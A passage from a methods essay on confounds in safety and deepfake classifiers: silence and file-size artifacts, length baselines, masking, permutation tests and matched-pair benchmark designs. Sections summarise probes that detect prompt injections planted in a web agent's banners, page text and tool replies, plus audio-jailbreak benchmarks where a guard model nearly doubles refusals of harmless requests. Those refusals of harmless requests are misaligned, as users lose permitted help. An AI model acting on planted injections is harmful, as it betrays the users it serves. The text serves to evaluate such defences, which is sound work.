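The boundary between silence and speech is another source of uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues removed silence using longer analysis windows, more of it remained. SENet's EER fell from 20.11% with 10-millisecond windows to 8.73% with 30-millisecond windows, so even leftover fragments of silence helped detection. Small errors in locating the boundary could also leave fragments of speech in recordings that should contain only silence. This may help explain why SENet detected A19 from silence with an EER of 12.8%, even though A19 leaves non-speech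 frames unchanged.

### Telling an artifact from a trace of forgery

*ASVspoof 2021* (2022), written by the challenge's organisers, holds that a difference in the length of silence should not help a detector, since it is a property of the database, but that the contents of the silence may be a legitimate sign of forgery.

The evidence supports their view of length. Zhang and colleagues found that in a different dataset, FAD, speech from a Tacotron2 system had about the same share of silence as genuine speech. The shortage of silence in A10 is therefore an artifact of how the system was set up and its output prepared, not an inherent feature of this kind of text-to-speech.

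A forger can also correct the length of the silence within seconds. When Zhang and colleagues added silence from genuine recordings to both ends of the fakes, SENet's EER rose from 1.14% to 23.05%. Silence from other fakes raised the EER only to 2.65%, and made A18's fakes slightly easier to detect. Both kinds of padding lengthen the silence, so SENet must also have relied on how the silence sounds.

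It is harder to tell whether the sound in these silences comes from forgery, because the studio and microphone also affect it. Training a detector with the silence set to zero and then testing it on another dataset helps separate these causes. Removing the sound should make the detector worse on the new data if the sound reveals forgery in general, and better if the detector would otherwise learn only how one dataset's silence sounds.

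SENet fits the second description. After training on ASVspoof 2019, it had an EER of 45.09% on the 2015 evaluation set, which fell to 13.15% when Zhang and colleagues set the silence to zero. LCNN improved slightly, and AASIST barely changed (1.99% against 2.02%). On the 2021 deepfake data, all three improved by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points. So a good part of what SENet learned from silence was useful within ASVspoof 2019 but did not carry over. The reason may be that recording conditions had changed or that other synthesis systems leave different traces.

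ASVspoof 2021 included a hidden set of recordings with the non-speech removed, which entrants did not know about. The top ten detectors did substantially worse on it than on the normal evaluation data, particularly against text-to-speech. They also did worse on the hidden set's replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of a genuine voice through a loudspeaker. Replaying a recording doesn't change how long its silences are, so the sound of the silence probably helped to reveal the loudspeaker, which would be a legitimate cue.

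The deepfake track of the same challenge added genuine recordings from two new sources, the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020. One leading entry had an EER of 0.33% when both the genuine and the fake recordings came from ASVspoof 2019. With genuine recordings from the 2018 source and fakes from every source, its EER was 23.39%. The detector had apparently learned what genuine recordings in its training set were like, and rejected those that differed.

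To see whether silence was involved, the organisers scored recordings by their share of non-speech alone. This score separated genuine from fake recordings within ASVspoof 2019 with an EER of 24.98%, and separated ASVspoof 2019's genuine recordings from those in the 2018 source with an EER of 11.90%. The share of silence was therefore better at identifying a genuine recording's source than at identifying a fake. The organisers infer that the entrants' detectors probably learned this difference between sources at least in part, though they did not test the detectors for it directly.

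### Newer speech and video datasets

*ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes a database built from non-studio recordings of more than 4,000 speakers. These recordings replace VCTK, the earlier source of speech, which has around 100 speakers. The change should make it harder for a detector to rely on the sound of one room.

The length of silence still leaks a little information about the label. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), a report on one team's entry, measured the delay before speech in each recording. Most recordings in the training set have no delay, and those with one are either genuine or come from two of the attack systems, A07 and A08. Since most genuine and fake recordings start immediately, a rule based on delay would tie on most pairs of one genuine and one fake recording, and it could not do nearly as well as it did in 2019. Delays in the development set are negligible and unrelated to the label,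 so a detector that learned the rule would gain nothing from it there. The team suggests trimming the training recordings or taking a similar precaution.

*Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fake videos in two popular datasets begin with a very brief silence, which is enough to separate real from fake almost perfectly. A detector that learned from ASVspoof 2019 that silence indicates a genuine recording would therefore get these videos wrong. This reversal is strong evidence of an artifact, since silence cannot be a general sign of both authenticity and forgery.

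In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) traced the silence in one of these collections, FakeAVCeleb, to the synthetic audio. The silence occurs in every category of fake that has a synthetic voice, including videos whose pictures are real. They trained a detector called SIMBA on every category except real pictures with fake voices, which they kept for testing. One version's AUROC fell from 0.9998 to 0.537 when they trimmed the silence from the start of the videos.

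Although the category was new to the detector, the other categories with fake voices have the same silence. Fomin warned that holding out one text dataset at a time has the same weakness.

Klemt and colleagues fixed this by starting each training clip at a random point in the video rather than always at the beginning, so the detector seldom trained on the opening silence. The same version of SIMBA then scored 0.939 on the original videos and 0.926 on the trimmed ones. Another version, which also spaced out the video frames it sampled, scored 0.993 and 0.985. The fake voices were therefore detectable without the silence, but SIMBA had relied on the silence when its training clips regularly included it.

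Klemt and colleagues propose a newer dataset, DeepSpeak v1, as an alternative to FakeAVCeleb. Most of its videos begin with some silence, and the lengths are similar for real and fake videos, except that the shortest silences occur mostly in fakes made with two lip-synchronisation methods. These are also the only fakes in the dataset with synthetic voices. When they trimmed the silence, the AUROC of one version of SIMBA fell by 0.05 for one method and 0.08 for the other. This leak is much smaller than the one in FakeAVCeleb, but large enough to change the ranking of closely matched detectors.

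Matching the silences would not remove every cue from such videos. Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026), in *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, scored videos by file size divided by duration, without using any picture or sound. They compared three datasets, including the million-video set from the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge:

| Dataset | AUROC, file size only | AUROC, file size per second |
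|---|---|---|
| 1M-Deepfakes (validation set) | 0.701 | 0.912 |
| FakeAVCeleb | 0.663 | 0.858 |
| DFDC | 0.500 | not reported |

In 1M-Deepfakes and FakeAVCeleb, fake videos tend to have larger files than real ones of the same duration. A logistic regression on size and duration also transferred between the two datasets, scoring 0.849 on FakeAVCeleb after training on 1M-Deepfakes and 0.865 in the opposite direction. The FakeAVCeleb figures are less precise because its test set has only 140 videos. The chance-level result on DFDC indicates that larger files are not a general property of deepfakes. Astrid and Foteinopoulou suspect that the fakes went through extra processing or encoding, but they have not established the cause, or whether it leaves traces in the picture and sound that an ordinary detector could learn.

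### Spoken prompts in audio-safety benchmarks

Audio language models accept spoken requests, and developers have begun to build guard models for them. Speech benchmarks often start as text. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes two, JALMBench and AJailBench, that convert written prompts from sources such as AdvBench into synthetic speech.

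This procedure could create a confound if the harmful requests are synthetic and the harmless ones are human recordings, or if the two sets come from different synthesis programs. In either case, the silence could reveal the source and therefore the label. A guard model trained on such a mixture might learn to flag synthetic voices. Using one program for everything prevents this, but differences in the written prompts still affect the timing because longer prompts take longer to speak.

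In their own experiment, Feng, Liang and colleagues used one program to voice 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, which rules out the voice as a cue. For the jailbreak versions, a language model rewrote the harmful requests before synthesis. Synthesis took 13 to 17 times as long for two of the attacks, probably because the rewritten requests were much longer. A classifier trained to separate these recordings from plain harmless requests could do well by measuring duration.

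One of the defences they tested, VoiceShield, is a guard model that processes the spoken request before the audio language model does. Averaged over ten models, it reduced the success rate of directly spoken jailbreaks from 17.6% to 0.4%, but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 17.1% to 30.7%. The extra refusals could come from caution about certain topics or from a tendency to treat synthetic speech as suspicious. The experiment measured attack success, refusals and delay, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations or show how far VoiceShield's verdicts depend on anything other than the words. Running the guard model on the same recordings with the speech silenced would test that dependence directly.

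## How to build a control

The four steps from Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber cover the removal, training and testing. A complete control also needs a list of suspects and a decision about what each result will mean. For the invented jailbreak benchmark with the lopsided template, the whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Name the content. Here it is the request that the user wants answered.
2. List whatever else could vary with the label, such as the template, length, language, punctuation and the collection each prompt came from.
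3. Choose a removal for each suspect. Deleting the request leaves the template, while keeping only the word count isolates length.
4. Keep the training and test split of the main result, and the same family of classifiers.
5. Write down what each possible score will mean.
6. Train a new classifier on the residue. To examine a finished classifier, add a frozen ablation.
7. Compare the residue's score with chance and with the main result.

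The list in step 2 is limited to what the experimenter thinks of. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a stricter standard for a related problem, using probes to test whether a language model saw a benchmark's items during training. The probes compare suspect items with items the model cannot have seen, and Braun requires that the two sets be impossible to tell apart better than chance from the text alone. Randomly dividing a single pool before training guarantees this, but sets from different dates or websites do not meet the standard. A safety benchmark's residue can meet it, although the benchmark itself can't fully do so because harmful and harmless requests ought to read differently.

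Step 4 keeps the model family the same, which rules out a second explanation for any gap. If a fine-tuned language model is used on the full prompts and a word counter on the residue, the baseline may be low only because the word counter is weak. For a probe, keeping the family means running the residue through the same language model and training the same kind of probe on the resulting activations. Wang and colleagues used the same splits for their naive Bayes classifier and their probes, which rules out the split as an explanation but not the difference in family.

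Step 5 comes before any training because an experimenter who has already seen a disappointing score can usually find a reason to discount it. Braun's protocol ends an audit without a verdict under certain conditions, and one of Braun's own audits ended that way because its two sets came from different periods. Erramilli discarded an entire test set meant to separate usable help with an attack from harmless discussion of the same security topic. A classifier based on weighted word counts solved it, even with one family of topics held out, and so did a linear probe, so the set could not show whether a probe recognised unsafe help or just vocabulary. Erramilli adds that more examples of the same kind would not have fixed this. The replacement study keeps the requested action fixed and varies whether the user has authority to request it.

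Step 7 compares two estimates, and both have errors. Braun's protocol subtracts an estimated baseline from a probe's result. On four audits, re-estimating that baseline with different random splits changed it more than chance alone changed the result. One audit had a *p* value of 0.0075 when Braun treated the baseline as exact, and 0.0745 after allowing for its uncertainty. A claim that a guard model beats its residue by three points needs an interval for the difference, not just for the guard model's score.

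### Length-only floors

Prompt length is the easiest possible confound to check, and ranking prompts by length alone sometimes gives an AUROC well above 0.5. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured this baseline on JailbreakBench, which matches each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same theme. The harmful requests average 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, and ranking them by length gives an AUROC of 0.654.

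XSTest has a much lower floor. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports an AUROC there of 0.508 for prompt length and 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. Probes on four language models scored between 0.878 and 0.931, and each beat the text classifier in all eight test folds, which is good evidence that the probes use more than length and vocabulary. Their lead shrank on OR-Bench, whose prompts other people wrote by a different method. Without retraining, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes between 0.669 and 0.840, so the weakest probe beat the text classifier by only 0.029.

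An experimenter can remove a length difference between two sets of prompts by sampling. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a study of whether probes can tell test prompts from ordinary ones, began with benchmark questions that had a median length of 248 characters and chat prompts with a median of 113. It divided the range of lengths into 30 bins and drew as many chat prompts from each bin as there were benchmark questions, which produced 1,076 of each. This matching equalises length but leaves differences in formatting and style, which need their own controls.

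### What to put in place of the content

Removing the content leaves a gap, and whatever the experimenter puts there can become a cue. The options differ in how much of the original item they keep:

| Replacement | What it preserves | What it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The surrounding text or image | Broken sentences and a shorter item |
| Constant filler, such as a grey patch or a fixed marker | The surroundings and the position of the gap | Unfamiliar input, and a visible outline of what has gone |
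| Length-matched placeholder | The surroundings, position and length | Repetitive text, possibly with a different number of tokens |
| Scrambled text | Also the characters, punctuation and visual density | Gibberish, which ordinary items do not contain |
| Harmless replacement | Also fluent wording and much of the grammar | New vocabulary, the rewriter's style and traces of the old meaning |

Strange filler can be acceptable in a retrained baseline, because the new classifier is trained on items of both classes that contain it. The choice of filler matters more in a frozen ablation, where the already trained classifier may react to the filler itself. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2022) points out this problem for grey and black patches in images.

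The outline of a gap can also reveal the label, even to a retrained classifier. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse experiments that delete the pixels an image classifier relies on most. Let *M* be the mask that marks the deleted pixels, *x*′ the image after filling the gap, and *Y* the label. Then

I(*Y*; *x*′) = I(*Y*; *x*′ | *M*) + I(*Y*; *M*) − I(*Y*; *M* | *x*′)

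The left side is the information about the label in the filled image. On the right, the first term is the information the remaining pixels add for someone who knows the mask, and the second is the information in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask would still add for someone who has the filled image. If the filler is a colour reserved for missing pixels, anyone can identify the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and all the mask's information about the label counts towards the score.

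If a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, blacking out the object leaves a black patch on the same side, and a classifier trained on such pictures can still answer correctly. The same thing happens in text if an experimenter replaces each dangerous phrase with a marker. Replacing the whole request with a single marker hides its length, while a length-matched placeholder keeps it, so the choice depends on whether the experimenter wants the control to preserve length.

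Rong and colleagues recommend filling gaps so that a classifier cannot easily find them. They report that with this kind of filler, a classifier gives much the same results whether or not it is retrained, and that skipping the retraining saves up to 99% of the computation.

Harmless replacement is the smallest of these changes and the one that most needs checking. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) used it to measure how much probes depend on a named confound. A probe's AUROC cannot reveal this dependence. For example, let *T* be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and let *N* be 1 for prompts with the template and 0 for prompts without it. One probe's score is *T*, and another's is *T* + 0.5*N*. Both give every harmful prompt at least 1 and every harmless prompt at most 0.5, so both have an AUROC of 1, but removing the template changes only the second probe's scores.

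Klein found that real probes for occupation differed in how much their scores depended on gender cues. When the training data paired surgeons with men and nurses with women 90% of the time, nearly all the probes had almost perfect AUROCs. Yet changing only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in a biography moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the distance between the average surgeon and the average nurse, depending on the probe. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the effect.

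Klein had two language models check whether each edit changed the confound and left the target alone. Both accepted between 41% and 93% of the edits, depending on the dataset. But when two language models reread a set of accepted edits that added or removed a negation, one rated 12% and the other 22% as broken or as having changed the opinion, its strength or a fact. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much a probe's score moves when an edit should not matter. The median shift was between 1% and 6% of the distance between the classes.

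### Prompt injection in a computer-use agent

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) applies both kinds of control to one set of probes, which are meant to detect prompt injections before a web-browsing agent acts on them. The agent runs on the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At each step of a task, it receives a screenshot, a text outline of the page and sometimes the reply from a software tool.

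Li and colleagues took 80 recorded task trajectories from the Mind2Web benchmark, each 3 to 24 steps long. They made three versions of each trajectory, planting an instruction at one step in a banner on the screenshot, in the page's text outline, or in a tool's reply. For each placement, they trained a logistic regression on 107,520 activation values per step. The training set had 48 trajectories. The test set had 20, with 20 injected steps and about 200 clean ones. The labels record whether a step contains a planted instruction, not whether the agent obeyed it.

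The retrained baseline takes four numbers as input for each step: the step's position in the task, the number of steps in the task, the prompt's length in tokens, and the difference in length between that prompt and the clean version of the same step.

| Place of the instruction | Probe, AUROC | Four numbers, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.614 |
| Text outline of the page | 0.705 | 1.000 |
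| Tool's reply | 0.771 | 1.000 |

The length difference guarantees both perfect scores. If *L*(*x*) is the length of prompt *x* in tokens and *x*₀ is its clean version, the difference is *L*(*x*) − *L*(*x*₀). A clean step is its own clean version, so the difference is exactly 0. An injected step is the clean prompt plus some extra text, so the difference is the number of extra tokens, which is always positive. Any threshold between zero and the smallest number of extra tokens labels every step correctly. A banner is part of the picture and adds almost no tokens, so the difference doesn't help detect it.

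Li and colleagues conclude that the two text tests cannot show whether a probe recognises malicious instructions. They also acknowledge that no monitor in real use could compute the difference between a page and its clean copy, because it has no clean copy. The probe doesn't have one either. The resulting 1.000 is therefore not a residue in the ordinary sense, because a removal map works on one item at a time and the difference requires two. Every benchmark that adds text to clean originals would give the same 1.000, even if a probe read the instructions perfectly. The result depends on how the test items were made and is little evidence of what the probe learned. For logs without clean copies, Li and colleagues recommend the other three numbers, which better match what the probe receives.

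They also ran a comparison that is more informative about the text probes. They replaced the malicious text with harmless text of roughly the same length and scored both versions of each step. The AUROC for ranking the malicious version above the harmless one was 0.355 for the page outline probe and 0.362 for the tool reply probe. The harmless text scored higher in 70% and 85% of the trajectories respectively. The lengths did not match exactly, but a probe that recognised malicious instructions should not have ranked them below harmless notices.

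### The matched banners

The four numbers do not explain the probe's AUROC of 0.998 on attack banners. Before training any probe, Li and colleagues had planned a test for this case, using harmless banners such as interface tips and cookie notices. The probe separated these from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.537. The plan required a gap of at least 0.20 between the two AUROCs, so the probe passed easily. But the harmless banners also differed from the attacks in colour, length and style, and the probe could have used any of those differences.

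Li and colleagues then made three matched controls by drawing new banners on the same screenshots, at the same steps, with the same position, size, font and colour. The first set contains gibberish made by shuffling the characters of the attack text. The second contains ordinary interface commands of about the same length as the attacks, such as a request to dismiss a tip. The third is the coloured box without any text. They scored all three sets with the existing probe, so this is a form of frozen ablation.

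| Banner | AUROC against clean screens | AUROC of real attacks against this banner (95% interval) | Pairs in which the attack scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 0.998 | – | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.327 to 0.647) | 55% |
| Harmless commands | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.585 to 0.867) | 90% |
| Box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.970 to 1.000) | 100% |

The probe separates gibberish from clean screens as easily as it separates the attacks from them, and it does not rank the attacks above gibberish. It scores the box without text much lower than the attacks, so it isn't simply detecting a coloured box. Text in the box seems to matter, whether or not anyone could follow it as an instruction.

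The results for the harmless commands are harder to interpret. The probe scored them highly too, averaging 0.830 out of 1, compared with 0.966 for the attacks. But it ranked the attack higher in 18 of 20 same-screenshot comparisons. It may have detected some of the meaning or responded to typographic features that only the attacks have. The gibberish keeps the attacks' characters, punctuation and capital letters, so its results don't rule out either explanation.

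The scores for attacks and gibberish were nearly all close to the upper limit of 1, so tiny differences might have determined the ranking. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with the probe's raw scores, which have no upper limit. The three AUROCs were 0.487, 0.718 and 0.990, almost the same as before.

Holding out part of the data would not have exposed the problem. When each combination of attack wording and screen position was withheld in turn, the average AUROC on the withheld banners was 0.992. The same wording remained in the training data at other positions, but withholding it at every position would not have helped either, because the test examples would still have been text in a banner.

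### What the authors allow and forbid

Li and colleagues set rules for what a paper may claim from these controls. It may claim that its probe distinguishes clean steps from steps with the tested kind of attack, on the tested split. If attacks clearly outscore the textless box, it may also claim that the probe distinguishes malicious banners from textless ones. It may not claim that the probe detects malicious content if the metadata baseline is saturated or if the interval for attacks against gibberish includes 0.5. They also rule out the claim that the probe ignores content, because the result for harmless commands is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning.

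Li and colleagues tested one model on one benchmark. Their check on a larger version of the model used eight test trajectories and no matched banners, so it shows only that the high headline score recurs. The 0.718 figure depends on all five harmless commands being representative. They suggest that future studies use at least 20 harmless commands in a range of styles.

The researchers fixed the probe and its acceptance criteria in advance, but added the metadata baseline and the matched banners after seeing the 0.998 result. They therefore present the controls as exploratory and list what they tried, including a second kind of gibberish that they dropped after a small pilot showed the same pattern. A confirmatory test would apply the same rules to a new set of trajectories. Until someone runs one, the gibberish result is a strong reason not to claim that this probe detects malicious content,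 and a weaker reason to expect the same of other probes.

### Keeping related items together

The steps of one web task resemble each other because they often show the same site and share a goal. If some were in the training set and others in the test set, a probe could score well by recognising the site. Li and colleagues therefore kept all the steps of a trajectory in the same set. The same applies to a prompt and its harmless rewrite, or to edited versions of one review, which Klein kept in the same set.

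Related items also make an interval look more precise than it is. The 200 or so clean steps in the test set come from only 20 trajectories, so they carry less information than 200 unrelated steps. A group bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole trajectories. Li and colleagues drew 20 trajectories at random from the 20 in the test set, allowing repeats, took all the steps from each one drawn, and computed the AUROC. They did this 1,000 times and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual steps would usually give an interval that is too narrow.

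If the items come in matched pairs, the pair is the unit to resample. When *The Entanglement Wall* compares probe scores before and after a change to the prompts, it uses the same resampled pairs for both conditions, so that a batch of easy pairs affects both equally. A comparison between a classifier and its null-input baseline should also use the same resampled pairs for both.

A bootstrap on the test set keeps the probe, the split and the attack wordings fixed, so its interval doesn't show how the result would change with other training trajectories or templates. If a classifier separates the test trajectories perfectly, every resample is also perfectly separated and the interval has zero width. This happens with the metadata baseline, whose interval is 1.000 to 1.000 for both text surfaces.

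### Permutation tests and what they leave in

A permutation test estimates how well a procedure would score if the labels meant nothing. The experimenter shuffles the labels, repeats the entire procedure, including any tuning, and records the score. After *m* shuffles, of which *b* score at least as high as the real labels,

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this test for a probe that has 8,192 inputs but only 100 examples, and so could fit any labels perfectly in training. It reruns the procedure with 200 shuffles for each layer of the model, which makes the smallest possible *p* value 1/201, or about 0.005.

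Repeating the training is important. In Braun's simulations, where there was no real difference to find, resampling the items with a fixed probe gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for shuffling the labels and refitting. Li and colleagues also trained a probe on shuffled labels. Its AUROC was 1.000 on its own training data and 0.492 on the real test labels, so memorisation alone cannot account for the 0.998. Because they reported only one shuffle, this is a check on the procedure rather than a full permutation test.

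Passing a permutation test is easy on a confounded benchmark. As *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) explains, a small *p* value rejects the hypothesis that the features and the labels are independent. That hypothesis is false if a template appears mostly on harmful prompts, or if harmful and harmless prompts differ in length. On the 200 JailbreakBench prompts that Zhang and colleagues measured, ranking by length has an AUROC of 0.654. Fewer than one shuffle of the labels in a thousand would produce a score that high, so a classifier that measured only length would pass the test. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a test does not show what separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and they shuffle labels only among prompts of similar length instead.

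This is a restricted permutation, like the shuffling of labels among hidden states at the same position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) describes the general method, which is to shuffle labels separately within each level of a confound. In the invented jailbreak benchmark, the experimenter would shuffle labels among the 475 prompts with the template, and separately among the 525 without it. Each shuffle would leave 450 harmful labels in the first group and 50 in the second, so a classifier that follows the template would always score 0.925. Its score on the real labels is also 0.925, so it fails the test. If the experimenter shuffled all 1,000 labels together, the scores would centre on 0.5 and the classifier would pass.

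The 2018 paper used the centre of the restricted scores to estimate how much the confound contributes. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019), from the same line of work, shows that such estimates can be biased and advises against them in general. The test can still show that a classifier uses something besides the confound, but subtracting 0.925 from a guard model's AUROC would not measure how much.

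### Intervals that contain 0.5

The interval for attacks against gibberish runs from 0.327 to 0.647, which includes 0.5 but also 0.6. A value of 0.6 would mean that the probe ranks attacks above gibberish somewhat more often than not. Li and colleagues describe the result only as a failure to rule out chance. A small enough test set will produce an interval containing 0.5 for almost any classifier, so using this criterion alone would reward experimenters for collecting less data.

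To support a claim of equality, the experimenter decides how large a difference would matter, then shows that the true difference is probably smaller. Klein does this with two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the usual 5% level, two scores count as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely within the chosen margin, which Klein set at 0.01 for AUROC. On restaurant reviews, 37 of the probes for one language model scored within 0.01 of the best. Only 9 passed the equivalence test, because the intervals for the others were too wide or too far from zero.

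With a margin of 0.05, the 90% interval for the banners would have to lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The interval from 20 trajectories is far too wide. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trajectories, so the test set would need about 145 of them, even if the estimate were exactly 0.5.

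## Pairs and crossed designs that defeat single-cue rules

A builder can arrange a benchmark's items so that a chosen cue cannot predict the label. The matched banners did this for one probe after the fact, by giving harmless text the same position, font and colour as an attack. A builder can do the same for a whole benchmark. If every photograph appears once with a safe request and once with an unsafe one, a classifier that sees only the photographs must score an AUROC of 0.5. However, balancing one cue often leaves another that still predicts the label, and sometimes creates a new one.

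### The Hateful Memes challenge

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook AI made an early attempt at this in safety classification. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) describes a set of 10,000 memes, each a picture with a caption, labelled hateful or not. They wanted a test that a model could pass only by reading the picture and caption together. In their example, the caption "love the way you smell today" is pleasant over a picture of roses and mean over a picture of a skunk.

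For hateful memes, annotators looked for harmless counterparts by changing either the picture or the caption, making the smallest change that would flip the label. Of the 1,000 memes in the test set, 400 are hateful only through the combination of picture and caption, 200 are harmless counterparts with a new picture, and 200 are harmless counterparts with a new caption. Another 100 are hateful through one part alone, nearly always the caption, and the last 100 are unrelated harmless memes.

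Two models given only the pictures had AUROCs of 0.537 and 0.577, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. A model given only the captions scored 0.690, and the best model given both scored 0.754, so the captions alone were enough to achieve most of the best model's improvement over chance.

The make-up of the test set explains how that was possible. A rule that flagged every caption found in a hateful meme would catch all 500 hateful memes and wrongly flag the 200 harmless ones that reuse those captions, but it would pass the other 300 harmless memes. Its AUROC would be 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.80. The counterparts lower the highest AUROC a caption-only rule can reach, but too few harmless memes share a caption with a hateful one to bring it down to 0.5.

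The training data also encouraged models to read only the image or only the caption. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) reports that the data contains 1,750 memes that are hateful through one part alone and only 1,300 that are hateful in combination. The models trained in that paper did worst on harmless memes that reused a hateful caption, where a model that reads only the caption would fail.

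The counterparts then became a cue. In *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech*, Zhong (2020) searched the data for groups of three memes in which one shares its picture with the second and its caption with the third. The first is the hateful original, and the other two are its harmless counterparts. Labeling memes by this pattern, without considering the content of their pictures or captions, was about 98% accurate for these groups in the development data. Memes in such groups make up about 40% of the development and test sets.

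Zhong used the rule to label such groups in the test set and added them to the training data. When a meme shared a picture or caption with only one other meme, Zhong marked the higher-scoring of the two as hateful. The final system had an AUROC of 0.923 and an accuracy of 86.8%, above the 84.7% that human annotators scored on an earlier test set. Zhong concedes that these rules may have little practical use outside the competition.

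Other entrants objected. In the competition forum thread *Phase 2 Submissions Cheating?*, VictorCallejas argued that searching for repeated pictures and captions went against the purpose of the contest. Another entrant considered it within the rules but suggested that a future round should require entrants to make each prediction independently of the other test items. That would close this leak, since the cue appears only when items are compared, as does the difference in length between an injected prompt and its clean copy.

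### Five suites in which half the input is enough

As in Hateful Memes, the label in later benchmarks of situational safety is meant to depend on a combination, in this case of a scene and a request, so either one alone counts as residue. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) audits five public suites to see whether they require both.

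They began with the labels, before running any model. Conditional label entropy is the uncertainty about an item's label that remains once its image is known:

H(*Y* | *I*) = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) · H(*p*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of items that use image *i*, *N* is the total number of items, *p*ᵢ is the share of that image's items labelled unsafe, and H(*p*ᵢ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no label with that share. An image that appears once with each label contributes 1 bit per item, while one whose label never changes contributes 0.

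| Suite | Images | Images with several requests | Label entropy given the image | AUROC from pixel statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 1,751 | 29 | 0.00 bits | 0.593 |
| MSSBench | 578 | 578 | 0.00 bits | 0.586 |
| MOSSBench, one part | 76 | 0 | 0.00 bits | 0.895 |
| VLGuard | 999 | 557 | 0.716 bits | 0.989 |
| MMSafeAware | 445 | 236 | 0.045 bits | 1.000 |

A zero in the fourth column can mean two things. Every MSSBench image appears with several requests and has the same label each time, so the requests make no difference to the labels. Most VSCBench images appear only once, so their entropy is automatically zero.

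The last column gives results for a linear classifier on coarse colour statistics, which separates MMSafeAware's labels perfectly. The two VLGuard figures are inconsistent. The entropy of 0.716 bits implies that 557 images carry both labels, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a lookup table with the best score for each image would reach an AUROC of only 0.721. No function of the pixels can beat that on the same labels, so the 0.989 must come from different labels or a subset of the items, and it is weak evidence that VLGuard can be solved from images alone.

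VSCBench and MSSBench appear safe by the pixel test, but a probe on a language model's activations does much better. Zhang and colleagues used two frozen vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. Both process the image before the request, and each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations at the image tokens cannot depend on the request. Swapping requests of equal length left those activations exactly unchanged. Probes trained on them had AUROCs between 0.8756 and 0.8990 on photographs absent from the training data.

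Some of this may come from detecting dangerous places. A probe that flags every cliff edge has learned to detect a real hazard, but it would also flag a harmless request to describe the view. When Zhang and colleagues trained such probes on one of the two benchmarks and tested them on the other, however, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. A probe that detected hazards in general should have transferred better. The probes may also be using the origin of the photographs as a cue, since image size alone predicts most MSSBench chat labels.

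### Changed verdicts that add no information

The activations at the prompt's last token can reflect both the image and the request. Zhang and colleagues first ran a frozen ablation to test whether probes on those activations used the request. They trained a probe on complete inputs, froze it, and replaced each request with a neutral placeholder or another item's request. This flipped between 6.3% and 32.2% of the predictions on the public benchmarks.

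To test whether the requests were helping the probe, Zhang and colleagues trained new probes on inputs without requests and compared them with probes trained on complete inputs. When training and test data shared no photographs, the probe without requests did at least as well in 12 of 16 combinations of model, benchmark and depth. In the other four, the requests added less than 0.02 to the AUROC.

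The two results are compatible because a new prompt that lowers every score equally can push items below the threshold without changing their ranking. A count of flipped predictions measures how sensitive a probe is to the request, but only the comparison with a retrained probe measures whether the request helps the probe rank the items.

The labels partly explain the result. Each image in these two benchmarks has a fixed label, so the request adds nothing for a classifier that already judges every image correctly. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that no probe could pass their test on such data. The test required an AUROC of no more than 0.60 without the request and an increase of at least 0.10 with it. But a weaker classifier could still benefit, because a request about running might help it detect the cliff. The request would then provide usable information in the sense of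 Xu and colleagues, even though the mutual information is zero.

### A control that can pass

A test that fails everywhere may itself be faulty. The probes could be too weak to detect requests at all, or the code could contain a bug. A positive control checks for these problems by running the same procedure on data where it should succeed.

Zhang and colleagues built their set from MOSSBench, using 198 photographs that each appear with one benign and one harmful request. The label entropy is 1 bit given the image and 0 bits given the request, the reverse of MSSBench. A probe without the request must therefore score exactly 0.5, and one with the request should score much higher. On both models and at all four depths they tested, probes without the request scored 0.5000 and probes with it scored between 0.869 and 0.963. This shows that the procedure can detect the use of a request, so its failures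 to do so on the public benchmarks are informative.

They applied the same reasoning to their software. An earlier version of the code had filed activations under the wrong items, so they wrote a check that every saved file had to pass before analysis. They also ran the check on deliberately scrambled copies. All 12 files passed and all 12 scrambled copies failed. This is better evidence than the 12 passes alone, because a check that accepted everything would also have passed those files.

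### One photograph with two requests
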